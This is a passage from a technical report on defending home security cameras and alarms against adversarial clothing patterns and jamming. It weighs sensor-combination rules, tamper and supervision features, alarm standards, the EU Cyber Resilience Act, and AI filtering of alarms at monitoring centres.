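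DetectorGuard, the certified defence that preceded *ObjectSeeker*, issues an alert when it detects a possible attack. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, it gave false alerts on 1.4 to 5.2% of clean pictures, depending on the detector and the set of photographs. If it checked one picture per clip, it would give 3 to 10 false alerts a day, and more if it checked more pictures per clip.

Limiting false warnings to one a month would require a rate of about 1 in 6,000 clips, or 0.017%. To claim that rate with 95% confidence, a maker would have to test about 18,000 independent clean clips without a single false warning. The clips would also have to include striped umbrellas, delivery logos and children in costumes.

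Defences that silently repair the picture avoid this problem but can cause a worse one. If a removal method mistakes a person for a patch, as PAD sometimes did, the detector misses that person even though there was no attack. A system could prevent this by running the detector on both the original and the repaired picture and sending an alert if it finds a person in either, though this would take more computation and cause some extra false alarms. *ObjectSeeker* does something similar when it keeps the original boxes.

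Adversarial training seems the best fit for a home camera. It produces no warnings of its own, adds no computation on the device, and takes the maker a few days of training. However, there is no established method for applying it to small detectors, and detectors trained this way still miss some people wearing adversarial patterns. A door contact or another sensor might catch some of them.

The results above come from researchers' own copies of detectors, not from home cameras on sale, so they don't establish whether any maker uses one of these defences. A customer would find it hard to tell. Adversarial training changes only the detector's weights, so a camera with this defence looks and behaves like any other until someone walks past wearing a pattern designed to fool the detector.

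## Defences that act on the whole system

The fourth of the five conditions for an unflagged intrusion is that no other sensor reports the intruder. A patterned shirt that fools a camera has no effect on a door switch, and a radio jammer that blocks wireless sensors has none on a wired one. Whether an attacker can meet this condition depends partly on how many sensors the house has and partly on the rule the system uses to combine their reports.

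### Either sensor or both

Suppose a camera with a person detector catches 90% of intruders, a PIR sensor catches 80%, and their misses are independent. If the system sends an alert when either one fires, it misses only the 2% of intruders that both sensors miss (0.1 × 0.2) and catches the other 98%. If the system waits until both have fired, it catches only 72% (0.9 × 0.8), which is worse than either sensor alone.

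People accept the lower figure because it comes with far fewer false alarms. If the camera gives a false alarm on 2% of nights and the PIR sensor on 3%, alerting on either produces about 18 false alarms a year, while requiring both on the same night produces about one every four and a half years. This reduction is very attractive because police forces find that nearly all burglar alarms are false. Many motion sensors therefore combine a PIR sensor and a microwave sensor in one housing and raise an alarm only when both react.

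The drawback appears when someone attacks one of the sensors. In the table, a pattern cuts the camera's detection rate from 90% to 5%. The last row adds a third sensor with the same rates as the PIR sensor and requires any two of the three to fire.

| Rule | Intruders caught | Caught when a pattern defeats the camera | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either sensor | 98% | 81% | 18 a year |
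| Both sensors | 72% | 4% | 1 in 4.6 years |
| Any two of three | 93% | 66% | 3 in 4 years |

If a system raises an alarm only when both of its sensors trigger, an attacker can prevent the alarm by defeating either one. Requiring any two of three sensors to trigger keeps most of the reduction in false alarms that comes from requiring both, and defeating one sensor no longer blocks the alarm, but the household has to buy a third sensor.

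Combined PIR and microwave units also have a weakness even when nobody is trying to deceive them. A PIR sensor reacts best to someone walking across its zones, while a microwave sensor reacts best to someone walking towards or away from it. A unit that needs both signals is therefore at a disadvantage in both directions.

### When sensors fail together

The 98% figure assumes that the camera and PIR sensor miss people independently. If the PIR sensor misses everyone the camera misses, the system catches 90%, the same as the camera alone. A power cut can disable every device without a battery, and a jammer can block signals from every wireless device on the jammed frequencies. Two identical cameras share their detector's weaknesses, so the second helps mainly if it films from a different angle.

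A milder example is specially designed clothing that can make a colour camera and a thermal camera miss the wearer at the same time.

A battery-powered camera that sleeps until a PIR sensor wakes it works like a system that requires both the sensor and the camera to detect an intruder, and it catches 72% of intruders. It is worse than such a system in one respect, because it does not record an intruder who gets past the PIR sensor.

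A second way of waking the camera would help. If a door contact independently registers 80% of entries, at least one of the two sensors wakes the camera 96% of the time, and the camera detects 86% of all intruders. If the contact can also send an alert by itself, the system detects 94%.

### Devices that report trouble

| Measure | Failure it catches | What still gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
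| Door or window contact | A camera or motion sensor misses the intruder | Entry through an opening that has no contact |
| Tamper switch | Somebody opens the device or pulls it off the wall | Interference from a distance |
| Masking detection | Somebody covers the sensor | A pattern worn in front of an uncovered sensor |
| Supervised radio link | Jamming, a flat battery or a broken sensor | A burglary that ends before the system reports the lost contact |
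| Local recording | The internet connection fails | Theft of the recorder |
| Continuous recording | The trigger or the detector misses the intruder | Loss of power |

A door contact is the simplest defence against an adversarial pattern, since it detects the door opening rather than the person. But it can't distinguish a burglar from a resident, so it is useful only while the system is armed. It may also miss a burglar who climbs through a broken pane without opening the door or window.

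An intruder who masks a motion sensor usually covers it during the day, while the alarm is off, and returns at night. Detectors with anti-masking typically shine infrared light at their own window and measure how much is reflected, which changes when something covers the window. This check wouldn't detect an adversarial shirt. A camera could check for a sticker on its lens by comparing its picture with an older one, although a sticker that adds only a faint tint might be mistaken for dirt or evening light.

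In a supervised radio link, each sensor sends a short message at regular intervals, and the control panel reports a fault if it hears nothing for too long. The European standard for these links, EN 50131-5-3, covers lost contact and includes tests for radio interference and for false messages or substituted components, according to *EN 50131-5-3:2017*, a summary from the standards seller iTeh Standards. The standard also requires the sensors to make contact before the owner arms the system, so a system with a dead sensor should not arm normally.

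The time limits for homes are long. FIA's *Some Key Differences Between Fire & Security Wireless Product Standards* (2020), a guide from a British fire-industry body, gives the longest time a system may take to report lost contact. The standard has four grades, from lowest risk to highest.

| Grade | Limit for reporting lost contact |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 240 minutes |
| 2 | 120 minutes |
| 3 | 100 seconds |
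| 4 | 10 seconds |

Most burglaries are over within about five minutes. If a Grade 2 system waits the full two hours allowed before reporting a silent sensor, and its sensors report every 20 minutes, the fault report comes 100 to 120 minutes after jamming starts, because the last message arrived up to 20 minutes before the jamming. A system with separate interference detection may react sooner, and manufacturers can set delays shorter than the maximum. A Grade 3 system would report the loss while the burglar was probably still inside.

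More frequent reporting drains batteries faster. A sensor that reports every 30 seconds sends 2,880 messages a day, 40 times as many as one that reports every 20 minutes. Frequent reporting also produces more fault reports after harmless dropouts, and an owner may learn to ignore those too. A fault report also has to get out of the house, which is difficult if the jammer blocks the panel's own connection, although a siren wired to the panel would still work.

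An alarm signal must get through within 10 seconds, according to FIA, but the standard doesn't require two-way communication. A one-way sensor gets no confirmation that the panel received its message, so it can only repeat it. Manufacturers may also self-certify their wireless security products, whereas wireless fire detectors need independent certification.

### Recording without waiting for a detection

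A camera that saves video to a memory card or to a recorder in the house keeps recording when the internet connection fails. Jamming does not interrupt recording to a memory card inside the camera or to a recorder connected by cable, but it does cut off a recorder that receives video over Wi-Fi.

Continuous recording keeps footage whether or not the detector flags anything. If a pattern hides an intruder from the detector for the whole visit, the video still shows him. Mains-powered cameras can record this way with a moderate amount of storage. A video stream of 2 megabits a second fills about 22 gigabytes a day, so four cameras need roughly 1.2 terabytes for two weeks. Battery-powered cameras can rarely record continuously because it drains the battery too quickly.

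Nobody sees such a recording in time to flag an intrusion, but it becomes a defence if a second detector of a different design checks the video a minute or two later. The texture that Huang and colleagues made for YOLOv2, for example, rarely hid anyone from the newer YOLOv12n. An attacker who expects the second model could optimise one pattern against both, though probably with a weaker effect on each.

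The recordings would also let a maker measure how often its cameras miss people. If a camera records only after it detects something, the worst misses produce no footage, so the maker can't count them.

### Checking whether the evidence fits together

People normally enter a camera's view through a door or at the edge of the picture, so a detector that first finds someone ten metres from any door or edge has probably missed them on the way there. Dela Cruz and colleagues propose using such breaks in a path, and sudden changes of identity, as signs of an attack. They also suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning.

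The best evidence on consistency over time comes from the tracker tests by Huang and colleagues, in which a tracker that follows its target by appearance failed only 6% of the time. Such a tracker can keep following a person through the gaps in detection that a pattern creates, but only after the detector has found the person once. Paths also break for innocent reasons, such as a person walking behind a parked car or a hedge, so sending an alert for every broken path would add false alarms.

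An alarm for disagreement between sensors is of limited use if both are person detectors. When only one reports a person, a system that accepts either report has already sent an alert. When a pattern fools both, they agree, so the alarm doesn't go off. Zhu and colleagues measured miss rates of 61% and 64% for their colour-and-thermal clothing. If the errors were independent, the detectors would disagree in about 47% of picture pairs, both would find the wearer in 14%, and both would miss him in 39%.

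The check is more useful when one sensor is too unreliable to raise an alert alone. An outdoor PIR sensor may fire thirty times a day because of cats and warm air, and the camera will correctly detect no person each time. It is much more unusual for a front door to open while the hall camera detects nobody. In an armed house, that combination should trigger its own alert, and most owners would rarely get a false one.

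Dela Cruz and colleagues describe defences for surveillance systems as fragmented. A method that works against one kind of pattern or sensor often fails with another, and many improvements disappear when the camera or the distance changes. They favour several partial checks over a universal remedy. Their argument is sound, but they leave open how many false alarms the combined checks would cause, which would determine whether a household kept them on.

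### What alarm standards require

EN 50131 is the European family of standards for intruder alarms. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Alarm systems* (2010) made the European system requirements an international standard. EN 50131 has four grades, which take account of the type of building, the value of its contents and the kind of intruder to expect. Security World Market's *Norbain demystifies intruder alarm grading*, a distributor's guide, places homes in Grade 1 or 2.

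In a trade article about the standard's introduction, Nicholas links anti-masking detectors to Grade 3, the grade insurers settled on for most commercial buildings. An ordinary home alarm may therefore meet its grade even if it cannot report that somebody has covered a motion sensor. Separate requirements for tamper detection specify which components to protect and which kinds of interference to detect. A draft standard for control panels, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Alarm systems*, lists tamper, fault and masking signals separately from intruder signals, so a panel can respond to each differently.

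The headings in IEC's standard also cover attempts to shorten a motion detector's range and to substitute components. None covers inputs crafted to fool a learned model, which is unsurprising for a text from 2010. The series has parts for PIR, microwave and glass-break detectors and for door contacts, but none for cameras. The system standard excludes outdoor alarm systems and does not specify how much a system must detect. A certificate for a particular grade is therefore good evidence about how a system handles cut cables and opened housings, but very little evidence about how well an outdoor camera detects people.

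### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to products with digital components, lists security cameras and alarm systems for smart homes as "important" products. Their makers must follow an approved European standard or have an outside body assess the product.

Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, including in products already on sale. The rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Cameras that reach the market before then are exempt from the main requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them later, but units of the same model that reach the market afterwards must comply. Fines for breaking the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

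Those requirements match some causes of an unflagged intrusion better than others:

- Products must protect their essential functions against denial-of-service attacks. Jamming is arguably one, and local recording would be a sensible way to limit the damage.
- They must protect data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes. This should cover a burglar who gets into a camera's software and raises its alert threshold.
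- Makers must list the main software components. That might reveal that a camera uses a bought detector, but the act doesn't explicitly require a record of the pictures that trained it.
- Makers must test security regularly and provide updates, normally for at least five years. A retrained detector could be such an update.

The essential requirements don't mention adversarial inputs. Makers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, but a published pattern that hides people from a particular camera could arguably be either such a vulnerability or an ordinary limit on accuracy. The same question arises with the reporting duty, which applies when a malicious person exploits a flaw in the product. A burglar in an adversarial shirt seems to fit that description, but the maker would first have to learn of the burglary and work out why the camera raised no alert. Harmless findings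 from good-faith research don't have to be reported.

Detailed standards could settle this. The timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* scheduled the first for the third quarter of 2026 and more for 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the act applies in full. In July 2026, the Commission proposed delaying the 2026 drafting deadlines by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026).

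### Alarm scores and AI filters

In the United States, some monitoring centres now score each burglar alarm before they call the police. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* defines five levels and lists nine certified centres, including ADT and SimpliSafe.

| Level | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No call to the police |
| 1 | A call with little or no further information |
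| 2 | A person is present, or very probably present, with unknown intent |
| 3 | A confirmed threat to property |
| 4 | A confirmed threat to life |

Under a draft of The Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024), every intrusion alarm starts at Level 1, and operators and software can then raise or lower the level. Video analysis can raise an alarm to Level 2 without an operator seeing the video. Radar or Wi-Fi sensing that indicates human movement can also raise it to Level 2. At Levels 1 and 2, the monitoring centre tries to reach the owner before calling the police, but it calls the police immediately for a Level 4 alarm.

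An attack on a camera can therefore matter even when a door contact works. Either sensor can trigger the alarm, but if the contact fires and the video software finds nobody, the alarm may stay at Level 1. Police in a city like Seattle no longer respond to a sensor signal alone, so they would not come without audio, a witness or some other confirmation.

Software can also lower an alarm to Level 0 if its analysis confirms that there is no threat. This use of AI filtering carries the most risk for a homeowner, because if the software is wrong, the police are not told about the alarm.

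Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alarms, of which 200 are real. A filter removes 80% of the false ones and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones. It discards 7,850 alarms, including 10 triggered by real intrusions. The share of real alarms among the rest rises from 2% to almost 9%, which is a great improvement for the police. The centre could truthfully advertise the 80% reduction in false alarms without telling customers that the filter also discarded 10 real ones.

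The draft requires centres to check a random sample of alarms at least every 90 days. The largest sample is 200, normally with at least 40 at Level 2 or above, which leaves at most 160 for the lower levels. Even if all 160 were discarded alarms, the chance of finding at least one of the 10 real intrusions would be about 19%. Centres must take corrective action if accuracy falls below 80%, but about 99.9% of the filter's discards in this example were correct.

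The sample is also a poor test for deception because reviewers judge each score by the information available when the centre handled the alarm. The draft allows a centre to keep a description of the event or data about the decision instead of the video, so a reviewer may have only the software's mistaken result that nobody was there. A reviewer who watched the clip would probably notice a man in a strange shirt. The scoring procedure also doesn't test the software with crafted inputs.

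Matching burglary reports against discarded alarms would be a better check. If a centre's customers reported 300 burglaries in a year and the filter had discarded alarms from 15 of those homes at the time of the break-in, at least 5% of the reported burglaries would have gone unflagged. Centres should have the alarm records, because they must keep them for 12 months, and insurers or the police could supply the burglary reports.
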